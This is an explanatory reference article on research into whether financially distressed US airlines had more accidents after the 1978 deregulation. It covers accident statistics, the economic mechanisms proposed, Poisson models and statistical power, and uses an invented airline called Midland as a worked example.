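# Airline financial distress and accident rates after US deregulation

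## Deregulation, airline finances and the safety question

An airline is in financial distress when it is losing money or may be unable to pay its debts. Since the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, economists have studied whether distressed airlines have more accidents than financially healthy ones. The research grew out of a political dispute over deregulation. Opponents expected competition to reduce airlines' profits and airlines to respond by spending less on safety.

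### What Congress changed in 1978

Federal control of the industry began in 1938, when Congress gave the government authority over prices, routes and safety standards (Navasarkian, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, 2022). By the 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote and enforced the safety rules.

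The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over domestic fares and routes. The Board could no longer reject a fare as unreasonable if it was between 50% below and 5% above a standard level, which was the July 1977 fare adjusted for changes in operating costs. The exceptions were predatory cuts and increases on routes that one airline dominated. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, an applicant still had to be fit, willing and able to provide a service but no longer had to show a public need for it, and airlines could add one route a year without review. The Board's main powers over domestic routes ended at the end of 1981 and those over domestic fares at the start of 1983, and the Board closed at the start of 1985.

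Safety "was never deregulated", as McKenzie (1991) put it in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, and remained the FAA's responsibility. Congress stated in the Act that it intended "no diminution" of the existing standard, and ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every January on how deregulation was affecting air safety. But the FAA had to oversee more airlines with fewer inspectors. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5.

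### The critics' fear

Keeping the FAA's rules did not remove the worry about safety, because the rules only set a minimum. If airlines had been exceeding that minimum while the Board protected their fares, competition could push them back towards it without any airline breaking a rule. McKenzie, who defended deregulation, accepted that this argument was solid in theory.

*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) quotes Thayer as a typical critic of deregulation, who wrote that competition forces companies to "cheat and cut corners in ways that are dangerous to their customers". In 1990 the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey blamed worse safety on the economic strain of intense price competition. Public opinion also moved towards regulation. McKenzie cites Roper Organization polls in which the share of people who thought the government regulated airlines too little rose from 16% to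 35% in the three years to 1987.

According to Rose, critics argue that deregulation lowers profits, that less profitable airlines spend less on maintenance and other precautions, and that accidents follow. This argument combines two separate questions. The first is whether flying as a whole became more dangerous after 1978, which requires comparing the industry's record before and after. The second is whether poorer airlines are more dangerous than richer ones, which requires comparing airlines with each other and can also use data from before 1978.

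Whether financially weak airlines have more accidents and whether flying became riskier after deregulation are separate questions that may have different answers. Financially weak airlines may have been riskier even under regulation. Or flying may have become riskier for reasons unrelated to airline profits, such as crowded airports or the loss of experienced air traffic controllers after the government fired those who went on strike in 1981.

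### Counting accidents

Most of the evidence on both questions consists of accident counts, and "accident" has a legal meaning. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. Turbulence that breaks a flight attendant's ankle counts as an accident, because almost any fracture is a serious injury. The definition excludes the failure of a single engine, or a hard landing that wrecks only the landing gear, if nobody is hurt. Fatal accidents make up at most about a fifth of the total in Rose's data.

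An incident is an event short of an accident that affects or could affect the safety of operations. Moses and Savage give the example of an aircraft hitting a baggage cart. Incidents give researchers more events to study, but airlines and crews report them themselves, and their willingness to do so changes. McKenzie cites the FAA's count of near collisions in the air. Until 1971, people who reported one were immune from penalties. After the FAA withdrew that immunity, reports fell from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972, a much larger drop than a year's improvement in safety could explain.

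The accident rate is the number of accidents per million departures. In 1985, large US airlines had 21 accidents in about 6.3 million departures, a rate of 3.3, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. Researchers divide by departures rather than miles because most accidents happen around take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one. Rose prefers counting accidents to counting deaths because, she argues, twenty accidents that kill 200 people in total indicate a less safe system than one crash that kills 200.

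The large airlines in these statistics are Part 121 carriers, which the FAA certifies under its regulations for larger aircraft. Smaller commuter airlines long operated under Part 135, with less demanding rules. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, places the boundary at 30 seats from 1978 and at 10 seats from 1997. *US Civil Aviation Accident Statistics*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), still gives it as more than nine passenger seats. The 1997 change brought many commuter flights into the Part 121 figures, so accident rates from before and after that year are hard to compare.

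### Did flying become more dangerous?

By most measures, airline safety did not worsen after deregulation. In *Fear of Flying?*, a survey of earlier research, Rose (1991) found that total accidents per million departures were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Passengers were changing planes somewhat more often by then, so the average journey involved more take-offs, but adjusting for this only reduces the improvement to 52%.

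A fall of that size is weaker evidence for deregulation than it looks, because accident rates had been falling since the 1950s. Rose fitted a trend to the years 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1990 to estimate what the rate would have been if nothing had changed. Actual rates stayed close to that line. In her 1987 paper, Rose had estimated the long-run decline at about 6.4% a year. A rate falling at that pace roughly halves in a decade, so the earlier trend accounts for most of the 54% fall. From 1987 to 1990 the rate was slightly above the line, and Rose could not tell whether that was chance.

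Savage, whose data ran to 1996, had reason to take those four years more seriously. He found that the accident rate had been flat since about 1980 and that by the mid-1990s it was well above the level projected from the 1960 to 1978 trend. Deaths per passenger mile had kept falling, at least until a run of very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. He attributed the flat accident rate to a lull in technology. Jets and better air traffic control had brought the great gains of the 1960s and 1970s, and nothing comparable had followed. He thought it a stretch to blame deregulation for that, which seems fair, though it is hard to prove either way. The record does rule out the critics' simplest prediction, that accident rates would climb back above their level under regulation.

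Later figures also show a decline in fatal accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives a rate of one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours for US airlines since 2001, significantly lower than in the previous two decades. According to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, nobody died aboard a scheduled flight of a major US airline in 2024. For 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, records 64 deaths in the crash of PSA Airlines flight 5342.

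### Why the industry average is not enough

An industry-wide accident rate mostly reflects the airlines that do most of the flying, so a group of small airlines could become much more dangerous without changing it much.

An industry-wide average can hide a much higher risk at some airlines, and this may have happened with the airlines that started up after 1978. Rose's survey reports calculations by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins of a passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight. For the industry as a whole, the risk fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period it was 1 in 11.8 million for the established airlines but 1 in 870,000 for 19 new ones, which was worse than the industry average under regulation. The figure for the new airlines rests on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, and most studies that count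 all accidents find new airlines no worse than others. A new airline is also not necessarily in financial trouble.

The same caution applies to the evidence on what caused accidents. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, accidents that begin with equipment failure should have become more common. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose also surveys, found that such accidents fell by 71% per departure between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents in general. This is good evidence against widespread skimping, but it covers only the established airlines, and an airline close to failure could have behaved differently.

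One possible way around the problem is to check whether the industry has more accidents after years of low profits. Rose tried this in 1987 with data for 1956 to 1984, relating each year's accidents to the industry's average profit margin in the year before. Higher profits went with slightly more accidents, the opposite of what the critics expected, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. She considered it a weak test because there were fewer than thirty years to compare and the average margin combined prospering airlines with failing ones.

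Accident rates differ enough between airlines to need explaining. Among 35 large airlines that Rose followed over three decades, rates in 1981–85 ran as high as 12.5 accidents per million departures, excluding the airline World, whose rate was above 51. World had two accidents in fewer than 40,000 departures during those years, so one accident more or less would have changed its rate by half. Data on individual airlines are needed to tell whether such gaps reflect bad luck or bad practice, and whether finances play a part.

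### Measuring an airline's finances

Those comparisons need a measure of how well off an airline is, and researchers have used several. An invented airline, Midland, can illustrate them. In its first year Midland takes in $200 million from tickets and freight and spends $190 million on fuel, wages, maintenance and other running costs. In its second year a rival starts flying the same routes, and Midland has to cut its fares while its costs stay the same.

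| Midland's accounts | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenues | $200 million | $192 million |
| Operating expenses | $190 million | $190 million |
| Operating profit | $10 million | $2 million |
| Operating margin | 5% | about 1% |
| Interest due on debt | $8 million | $8 million |
| Interest coverage | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. It equals one minus operating expenses divided by operating revenues, so in the first year it is 1 − 190/200, or 5%. Rose chose it because it does not depend on how an airline is financed. An airline with the same flights as Midland but no debt would have the same margin. In the table, a 4% fall in revenue removes four-fifths of Midland's operating profit, which helps explain why critics worried about price competition in particular.

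Interest coverage is operating profit divided by the interest due. In the first year, Midland's operating profit slightly exceeds its interest. In the second year, its profit covers only a quarter of the interest, and it must cover the other $6 million by drawing on its cash, borrowing more, selling assets or cutting spending. The otherwise identical airline without debt has the same thin operating margin but owes no interest.

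A bond rating is a grade that an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's gives a company's debt, based on how likely it thinks the company is to pay. Standard & Poor's grades run from AAA down to D, which means default, and anything below BBB− counts as speculative. Analysts base ratings on coverage and margins, and also on what they expect to happen next. They might downgrade Midland as soon as the rival announces its new routes, before any damage appears in the accounts.

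If Midland cannot pay its lenders, it may file for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure. Its creditors then have to stop collecting temporarily, and Midland keeps selling tickets and flying passengers under a court's supervision while it reorganises its debts.

Different measures of financial distress do not always identify the same airlines. An airline with a healthy profit margin can be close to default if it has borrowed heavily, while one that is losing money can be years from default if it has plenty of cash. A study that finds no link with accident rates using one measure might therefore find one using another.

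## How a shortage of money could lead to accidents

Which of these measures should correlate with accidents depends on how a shortage of money would cause them. Economists have proposed several ways this could happen, as well as reasons why even a failing airline might stay careful.

Airlines can buy safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, lists more frequent maintenance, newer aircraft, more experienced staff and more intensive training as ways of doing so. In return an airline can expect fewer accidents, and perhaps lower insurance premiums, lower wages and higher fares. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the choice into a formula. Let S be the probability that a flight ends without a crash, e(S) what the airline spends per flight to reach that level of safety, and D what a crash costs the airline. The expected cost per flight is then

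ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Each further gain in safety costs more than the one before, so the total cost of prevention and crashes falls at first and then rises as safety improves. It is lowest where a small further gain costs as much as it saves in crash losses, that is, where e′(S) = D. Savage argues that a rational airline would never be less safe than this, because spending more on prevention could lower its total costs and attract more passengers.

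He assumes that the airline has the money for prevention and expects to bear all of D. An airline in distress may lack the cash, or its owners may expect other people to bear part of D. Part of D is lost future business, which matters less to an airline that may soon close. Rose cites economic models for each possibility, under the headings of financing constraints, limited liability and reputation.

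### Financing constraints

A firm faces a financing constraint when it cannot raise money for an investment that would be worth making. Midland, the invented airline from the previous section, could not cover its interest out of profit in its second year. Suppose a training programme would cost Midland $3 million today and save it, on average, $4 million in crash losses two years from now. A healthy airline that could borrow at 10% a year would owe about $3.6 million after two years, which is less than the training would save. Midland's lenders fear a default and want 20%, so Midland would owe $4.3 million, which is more than the training would save. Lenders may also refuse the loan because they cannot easily check whether Midland will spend the money on training or on last month's fuel bill.

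Midland then has to cut something. It cannot stop buying fuel or paying pilots without cancelling flights, but it can postpone training, new aircraft, and any maintenance beyond what the FAA requires. Managers don't have to be reckless to make these cuts. Savage notes that those at a distressed airline may hope the savings will keep the airline operating until business improves. He also reports an argument by John Nance, a critic of deregulation, that a vice-president of maintenance finds it hard to resist demands for cuts because nobody can say how much risk a particular cut adds. Airlines have several layers of defence against error, and most accidents happen only when all of them fail, so an airline can remove one layer and see no harm for a long time.

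Airlines can sometimes spend less without becoming less safe. Rose's 1991 survey describes a study by Mark Kennet of the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation the airlines left more time between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. So airlines can cut some maintenance harmlessly if they choose well what to cut, though an airline that has run out of cash has less choice.

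### Limited liability

Shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares, however large the company's debts. When the company is near bankruptcy, this limit can make a bad gamble attractive to them.

Suppose Midland can save $2 million by deferring maintenance, but doing so adds a 2% chance of a crash that costs $200 million. The expected cost is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, which is twice the saving, so owners who had to pay the full cost would do the maintenance. But Midland's shares are worth only $50 million. If the crash happens, the shareholders lose that $50 million, Midland goes bankrupt, and the other $150 million falls on its lenders and on the people with claims against it. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. Because this is less than the $2 million saved, they defer the maintenance.

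With these numbers, owners will pay for the maintenance only if they have more than $100 million to lose, because 2% of $100 million equals the saving.

Golbe (1981), in *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior*, showed that the incentive is general. If a firm's returns become more variable but keep the same average, its shareholders can expect to receive more, because they share in the better outcomes but do not bear all of the losses in the worst ones. Midland's case is more extreme because the gamble benefits the shareholders even though it loses money on average.

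Golbe built on Bulow and Shoven's (1978) model, in *Forced Bankruptcy*, of the conflicts between a firm's shareholders, bondholders and bank. In that model, a firm's survival depends partly on how easily it can sell its assets and how soon its debts fall due. One airline can therefore be much closer to bankruptcy than another with the same losses, and only the owners of the closer one have much reason to gamble.

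Studies of companies in general suggest that such gambling is uncommon. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, found that only firms that managed to hide their distress shifted to riskier assets. They argue that creditors often restrain a distressed firm if they notice the trouble in time. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, found a U-shaped relation between debt and risk in American and European data, with moderately indebted firms taking the least risk. They attribute this to firms wanting to keep the option of issuing safe debt later. If airlines behave the same way, those with more debt could be more cautious, until the debt becomes heavy.

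### How insurance changes the sum

Airlines usually carry insurance, so they do not bear a $200 million loss alone. Suppose an insurer covers Midland's whole loss and charges the same premium whether or not Midland defers maintenance. The owners then save $2 million by deferring and lose nothing in a crash, so they gain from deferring whether the airline is rich or poor.

Now suppose that the insurer notices the deferred maintenance and raises the premium by $4 million, the amount it expects to pay out. Midland would have to spend $4 million to save $2 million, so its owners would prefer to do the maintenance, however small their stake. Bankruptcy would let them escape a bill that arrives after a crash, but Midland has to pay the premium now to keep its cover.

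| Midland's situation | Saving from deferring | Expected cost to owners | Do the owners gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, stake of $200 million or more | $2 million | $4 million | No |
| No insurance, stake of $50 million | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium unchanged | $2 million | None | Yes, whatever their stake |
| Full insurance, premium rises with risk | $2 million | $4 million | No, whatever their stake |

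In 1987 Rose wrote that insurers base liability premiums on an assessment of risk and have a strong incentive to monitor each airline, but three years later Moses and Savage wrote that premiums usually follow the record of the whole industry. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, whose work Rose surveyed in 1991, found that premiums do respond to an airline's own crashes. After a crash caused by pilot error, an airline's extra insurance costs came to about $10 million in 1990 dollars. But an increase that comes only after a crash is a weak deterrent. For Midland, a 2% chance of paying $10 million is an expected cost of $200,000, a tenth of what it saves by deferring.

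### Reputation

Passengers cannot inspect an airline's maintenance before they buy a ticket. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that when buyers cannot check quality in advance, a seller will keep its promises only if the price is far enough above cost. A firm that cheats on quality saves money right away but gives up the extra profit on its future sales, so it stays honest as long as that profit is worth more than the saving.

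A firm that may not survive has less future profit to protect. Suppose that Midland's good reputation earns it an extra $1 million a year, and that deferring maintenance would certainly ruin that reputation. If Midland has a 95% chance of surviving each year, it can expect 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19, more years of the extra profit. Ignoring interest, its reputation is worth $19 million, far more than the $2 million it would save by deferring maintenance. If the chance of surviving each year is only 50%, Midland can expect one more year of the extra profit, so its reputation is worth only $1 million and deferring maintenance pays. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* applies similar reasoning to airline service, treating quality as something a firm gives up cash for now to earn revenue later.

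Debt can make the problem worse. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that it can reduce a firm's ability to promise high quality credibly. They also found that debt may make a firm's promises more credible if its assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. A possible explanation is that the owners of a firm without debt could run it down, sell the assets and keep the proceeds, whereas lenders to an indebted firm would have first claim on that money. This exception could matter for airlines that own modern jets, but those that lease their fleets have few such assets.

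Midland's example overstates the effect of reputation, because passengers may never learn that an airline has cut its maintenance. According to Savage, an airline that becomes very careless may go several years without a visible increase in crashes. Meanwhile, it can keep charging the same fares as its safer rivals.

Savage uses the same lack of information to explain why airlines rarely compete on safety. Passengers cannot verify that one airline is safer than another, and even an airline cannot measure its own safety precisely. Economic theory suggests that airlines should offer different levels of safety at different prices, since this would relieve some of the pressure to cut fares. Advertising a low crash rate seems distasteful and reminds people of crashes, so airlines hint at safety instead, for example by mentioning how experienced their mechanics are. An airline therefore gains little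 from being safer than its rivals and may profit for a while if it is less safe.

Savage thinks that passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline even if they cannot rank the ordinary ones. According to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a firm may keep its quality up for the sake of a few customers who can observe it. In some models by the economist Carl Shapiro, firms provide more quality than they otherwise would to build a reputation. In another of his models, customers assume that every new firm sells low quality until it proves otherwise, so a good one has to charge low prices at first and recover the money later. An airline short of cash may not be able to wait for that money.

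### What passengers and investors do after a crash

If passengers avoided airlines that had crashed, owners would have a reason to spend on safety even if they were insured. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) tested this by comparing demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. It found little or no reaction before deregulation. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the estimated loss over four months added up to 10–15% of one month's traffic, and even that had only marginal statistical support. At Midland, which takes in $16 million a month, such a loss would be at most $2.4 million, so a 2% chance of it is an expected loss of less than $50,000.

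Passengers may react more strongly to crashes outside the United States. Savage cites a study covering Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, in which airlines lost about 22% of their monthly demand for two and a half months after a crash.

Share prices give another measure of the penalty, since they reflect what investors expect an airline to earn. Across 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, Borenstein and Zimmerman found that the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.5% over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. They describe such losses as quite small relative to the total social cost of an accident. The share-price losses are hard to reconcile with the same study's estimate of lost traffic. Rose calculates that the lost traffic implies more than $100 million in lost revenue per crash, with enormous uncertainty, and doubts that savings from carrying fewer passengers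 could explain the gap.

Mitchell and Maloney separated crashes by cause. After 34 crashes attributed to pilot error, share values fell by about 2.3% in two days. After 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, the estimated fall was about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Flight from Equity*, published in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation* in 1987, reported an early version of the study and concluded that passengers can identify less safe airlines and that market penalties reinforce government rules. These conclusions go further than the evidence allows. Rose points out that the difference between the two groups of crashes could be chance, and higher insurance costs account for a third to a half of the fall after pilot error. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in share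 prices after accidents, but attributed them to investors' use of airline stocks for short-term trading and concluded that the costs gave airlines no direct motivation to improve safety.

The record for aircraft manufacturers is similar. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure, and attributed part of the loss to market forces. Rose suspects that the average mostly reflects a single disaster, the 1979 crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. Chalk found no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed.

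Investors in 1979 may have worried more about the FAA than about nervous passengers. More recently, in March 2024, United Airlines lost $600 million in market value on news that the FAA was opening an investigation after a series of safety lapses, according to Fortune's *Air Safety* page.

Passengers did react after another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989. Rose describes a study of 14 routes in which one in three people who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided it in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, the aircraft's share of bookings was back to within 10% of its earlier level.

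Reputation may still discourage airlines from cheating on safety. Rose argues that passengers may learn little from a single crash, since even a careful airline has some risk of one. If airlines knew that passengers would abandon any airline proven to have cheated, they might never cheat, and researchers would see only mild reactions to accidents that were mostly bad luck. Researchers would see the same mild reactions if passengers were not paying attention.

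### Staff, regulators and managers

Pilots and flight attendants also have reason to resist cuts, since they spend more time on an airline's aircraft than any passenger. Rose expects them to oppose a decline in safety or demand higher pay for the risk. They have less power to do so if they cannot find equally good jobs elsewhere, which may well be true of staff at a failing airline in a bad year for the industry.

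An airline that barely meets the FAA's minimum standards cannot cut safety spending further without breaking the rules. Rose notes that compliance depends on what it costs, how likely the FAA is to detect a violation, and how large the penalty is. A fine is a weaker threat to an airline that may go bankrupt before paying it.

Managers, who decide what to spend on maintenance, may be more cautious than the limited liability example implies, because they stand to lose their jobs if a crash puts a weak airline out of business. Rose adds that where bankruptcy is very costly, firms will avoid anything that makes it more likely. Failing airlines also often merge with another carrier, and a buyer will pay less for one that has just had an accident. If a rival were ready to pay $120 million for Midland's shares, the owners would have that much to lose. The expected cost of deferring maintenance would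 rise to $2.4 million, and the owners would no longer gain from it.

### How a correlation could mislead

Even if poorer airlines do have more accidents, a shortage of money may not be the cause. Accidents also cost airlines money through repairs, claims, higher insurance premiums and lost traffic. Savage calls this a problem of "chicken and egg". Rose compares each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, which those accidents cannot have reduced. This may not solve the problem entirely, because an airline with lasting bad habits might crash one year, lose money as a result, and crash again the next year because of the same habits rather than the loss.

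Profitable airlines could also have fewer accidents because they are better managed. In that case, giving a badly managed airline more money would do little for safety. Researchers can partly account for differences in management by comparing each airline's accident rate in its more and less profitable years, although this does not help if the management changes in between.

Accounting can hide a real link between financial distress and accidents, because an airline that skimps on safety looks financially healthier than it is for a while. Maintenance is an operating expense, so if Midland defers $2 million of it in its second year, its operating profit doubles to $4 million and its margin rises from about 1% to about 2%.

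### What each mechanism predicts

If financing constraints are the main cause, accidents should depend on how short of cash an airline is. Interest coverage and liquidity, meaning the cash and other short-term assets an airline has to pay bills due soon, should both matter. The operating margin is a less direct measure of available cash because it counts depreciation, an accounting charge for ageing aircraft that uses no cash that year. The risk should rise gradually as money runs short, and with a delay, because a postponed overhaul takes time to cause harm. Smaller airlines should be more exposed because, as Rose suggests, large ones probably find it easier to raise money.

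Limited liability should matter only near bankruptcy. The natural measures of how close an airline is to bankruptcy are its bond rating and its debt relative to the owners' stake. Dionne and colleagues later developed a model of how debt affects airline safety. Accidents should change little until the owners' stake is small compared with the cost of a crash, and then rise sharply. Small airlines reach that point sooner, since a $200 million loss can exceed the owners' entire stake in a small airline but equal only part of the value of a large one. The effect should be weak wherever insurers or creditors monitor the airline closely.

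If reputation is the main cause, an airline's chance of surviving should matter most. Bond ratings should then predict accidents better than last year's margin, because the analysts who set them try to look ahead. The effect should be strongest at airlines that passengers know little about. Rose thinks the public may have better information about the largest airlines, so the effect should again be stronger at smaller ones.

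A link found only among small airlines would therefore fit all of these mechanisms. Airlines with poor profit margins but plenty of cash and no debt would be more revealing, because they can pay for maintenance, their owners have a lot to lose, and they are likely to survive. If these airlines still had more accidents, the cause would more likely be bad management, or managers taking risks because profits had fallen short of a target.

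## Why rare accidents make the link hard to detect

Testing any of these predictions means comparing airlines' accident records, and a single airline's record depends heavily on luck. Suppose Midland makes 50,000 departures a year with a true risk of 3 accidents per million departures. It can expect 1.5 accidents in ten years, or 3 if maintenance cuts double the risk. But even without the cuts, it has a 19% chance of three or more accidents in those ten years, and with them it has a 20% chance of no more than one.

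In *Airline Safety* (1979), Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel compared the fatal accidents of the 18 main US domestic airlines and found that the differences between them were smaller than chance alone would produce. They found significant differences among 40 international airlines, so large gaps in safety can show up in such data. Members of Congress later asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), their audit agency, whether it could publish safety indicators for individual airlines. In *Aviation Safety* (1988), GAO concluded that there were too few accidents to show significant differences between similar airlines.

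### The Poisson model

The percentages for Midland come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If an airline makes D thousand departures and has λ accidents per thousand departures on average, the probability of exactly n accidents is

P(n) = exp(−λD) × (λD)ⁿ / n!

The formula works well when there are many flights and each has a small, independent chance of an accident. To study finances, researchers let the accident rate λ depend on the airline's characteristics. In the version that Rose used in 1990, the expected number of accidents for airline i in year t is

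E(nᵢₜ) = Dᵢₜ × exp(Xᵢₜb)

X contains the airline's characteristics, and b contains their coefficients. Besides the operating margin, Rose included the average length of flights, the airline's flying experience, its share of international flights and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. Without such controls, if an unprofitable airline had accidents because it flew through Alaskan winters, the model could attribute them to its low profits. She also controlled for yearly changes that affected all airlines, such as better aircraft.

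The exponential keeps the predicted accident rate above zero, and the Poisson model allows counts of zero, so it can include years without accidents. In 1987 Rose had instead fitted ordinary regressions to the logarithm of accidents. Because zero has no logarithm, she had to insert an artificial value for 1980, when her industry figures contained no fatal accidents.

The model assumes that the variance of the accident count equals its average. Rose tested this assumption in 1990 and could not reject it. But she also found that airlines with more accidents than predicted in one year tended to have slightly more than predicted in the next, so her results may be a little less precise than they look.

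### Reading a coefficient

The margin enters the model as a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01. Rose's main estimate of its coefficient was about −0.97. A margin one percentage point higher therefore multiplies the expected accident rate by exp(−0.97 × 0.01), or about 0.99, a fall of about 1%.

Midland's margin fell from 5% to about 1%. With this coefficient, its accident rate would rise by about 4%, from 3 to 3.12 per million departures. At 50,000 departures a year, that means about one extra accident every 170 years. Nobody could detect such an effect at one airline, so researchers have to combine the records of many airlines over many years.

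Researchers usually pair each year's accidents with the previous year's finances, so that accident costs cannot affect the profit figure and spending cuts have time to do harm. One year is only a rough guess at how long that harm takes to appear. Rose tried longer delays and averages over several years, but her data could not separate their effects.

### How many accidents a test needs

A rough calculation shows how much data a study would need to detect an effect of this size. The calculation is this reference's own and does not come from any of the studies. It starts from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to stray from the truth by chance. For the margin coefficient,

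standard error ≈ 1 / (√N × s)

where N is the total number of accidents and s is the standard deviation of the airlines' margins. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many accidents. The spread of margins matters because airlines that are all equally profitable offer nothing to compare.

Rose's 1990 data covered 726 airline-years with an average of 1.348 accidents each, or about 980 in total, and margins had a standard deviation of 0.076. The formula gives a standard error of 0.42, but her actual standard error was 0.54. One reason for the difference is that the formula ignores the other variables in her model, which are partly correlated with margins. Another is probably that large airlines have many of the accidents, and their margins vary less. In her 1981–86 data, the standard deviation of margins was 0.047 for large airlines and 0.077 for small ones.

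By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A study has an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, known as 80% power, if the true coefficient is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the true coefficient is −0.97, the standard error must be no more than about 0.35, which requires roughly 1,450 accidents. That many accidents would take some 480 million departures at a rate of three per million, and large US airlines would need 76 years to make those departures at their 1985 pace.

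| Accidents in the data | Approximate standard error | Chance of detecting a coefficient of −0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 260 | 0.82 | 22% |
| 980 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 1,450 | 0.35 | 80% |

These figures are optimistic. With a standard error of 0.54, Rose's study had about a 44% chance of detecting such an effect, and 80% power would have required about 2,350 accidents. The true effect may also be smaller than her estimate, and a study would need four times as many accidents to detect an effect half as large.

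The same arithmetic explains why researchers seldom study fatal accidents alone. Only about 120 of the accidents in Rose's data were fatal, so a test based on them would fall near the top row of the table. Dividing the data also makes the estimates less precise. When Rose analysed ten years before deregulation separately from ten years after it, the coefficient stayed negative but its standard errors doubled.

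### The early studies

Three studies of airlines under regulation found little connection between finances and accidents. David Graham and Marianne Bowes (1979) looked at accident rates, maintenance spending and service complaints in a report for the Civil Aeronautics Board. Sobin and Armore (1980), of the Board's Office of Economic Analysis, studied the trunk airlines, the large established carriers that flew the main domestic routes. According to Rose's 1991 survey, Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) compared 11 domestic trunk airlines over 1963–66 and again over 1967–70. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the relation was not statistically significant.

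Rose thought that these samples were too small for strong conclusions. Suppose Golbe's 11 airlines averaged three accidents each per year, more than twice the average in Rose's data. They would then have had about 130 accidents in four years, and by the formula, a study of that size would detect a coefficient of −0.97 only 13% of the time. The estimate would come out positive, as Golbe's did, about one time in five. Combining the two periods would raise the chance of detection to only 22%. Both chances of detection would be lower if trunk airlines' margins varied less than those in Rose's broader sample.

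Golbe's result is therefore about what one would expect with or without a link as large as Rose's, but it is evidence against a very strong link among the trunk airlines. On the same assumptions, a four-year comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of −3.2, at which an airline with a margin ten points lower has nearly 40% more accidents.

Even a much larger study of the same airlines might not have settled the question for the years after 1978. If regulated fares kept the trunk airlines out of serious financial trouble, researchers could not learn from their records how an airline in such trouble behaves. The trunks were also the largest airlines, and Rose later found no clear link among the largest airlines either.

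In 1988 GAO counted as many studies that found no relation between finances and safety or maintenance as studies that found at least a weak one. It concluded that research did not support using financial data as a definitive indicator of an airline's safety. That conclusion was reasonable for ranking airlines, but the tally is less useful as evidence on whether a link exists, because it gives studies with little chance of finding an effect the same weight as studies with a better chance.

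### Tests on industry totals

Pooling all airlines' accidents makes each year's figure steadier but leaves very few figures to compare. Rose's test of industry profits, which became a book chapter in 1989, was inconclusive whether she used total accidents, accidents per departure or fatal accidents, and whether she used profits from the same year or the year before. She also tried to estimate separate effects before and after deregulation, but there were too few years after 1978 for a useful estimate. Golbe's earlier test of industry totals for 1952–72 was similarly inconclusive after allowing for the number of departures and the state of the economy.

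Industry-wide figures can hide a real link between profit margins and accidents. If one airline's margin rises by five points while an equally large rival's falls by five, the industry's average margin does not change. The extra accidents at the rival nearly cancel the reduction at the first airline, so the accident total hardly changes either.

A link confined to small airlines would also be almost impossible to detect in the industry's accident rate. If airlines with 5% of all departures became 20% more dangerous after a bad financial year, the industry's rate would rise by only 1%. Large US airlines had 15 to 25 accidents a year in the mid-1980s, and when 20 are expected, chance alone typically moves the actual count by four or five, or 20% to 25%.

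Other researchers have used causality tests, which usually check whether past values of one series help to predict another. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability and growth in the load factor, the share of seats filled, cause accidents or deaths. But profitability has no such effect when the test includes only profitability and accidents. Because the result depends so much on which other variables are in the model, it is weak support for either side.

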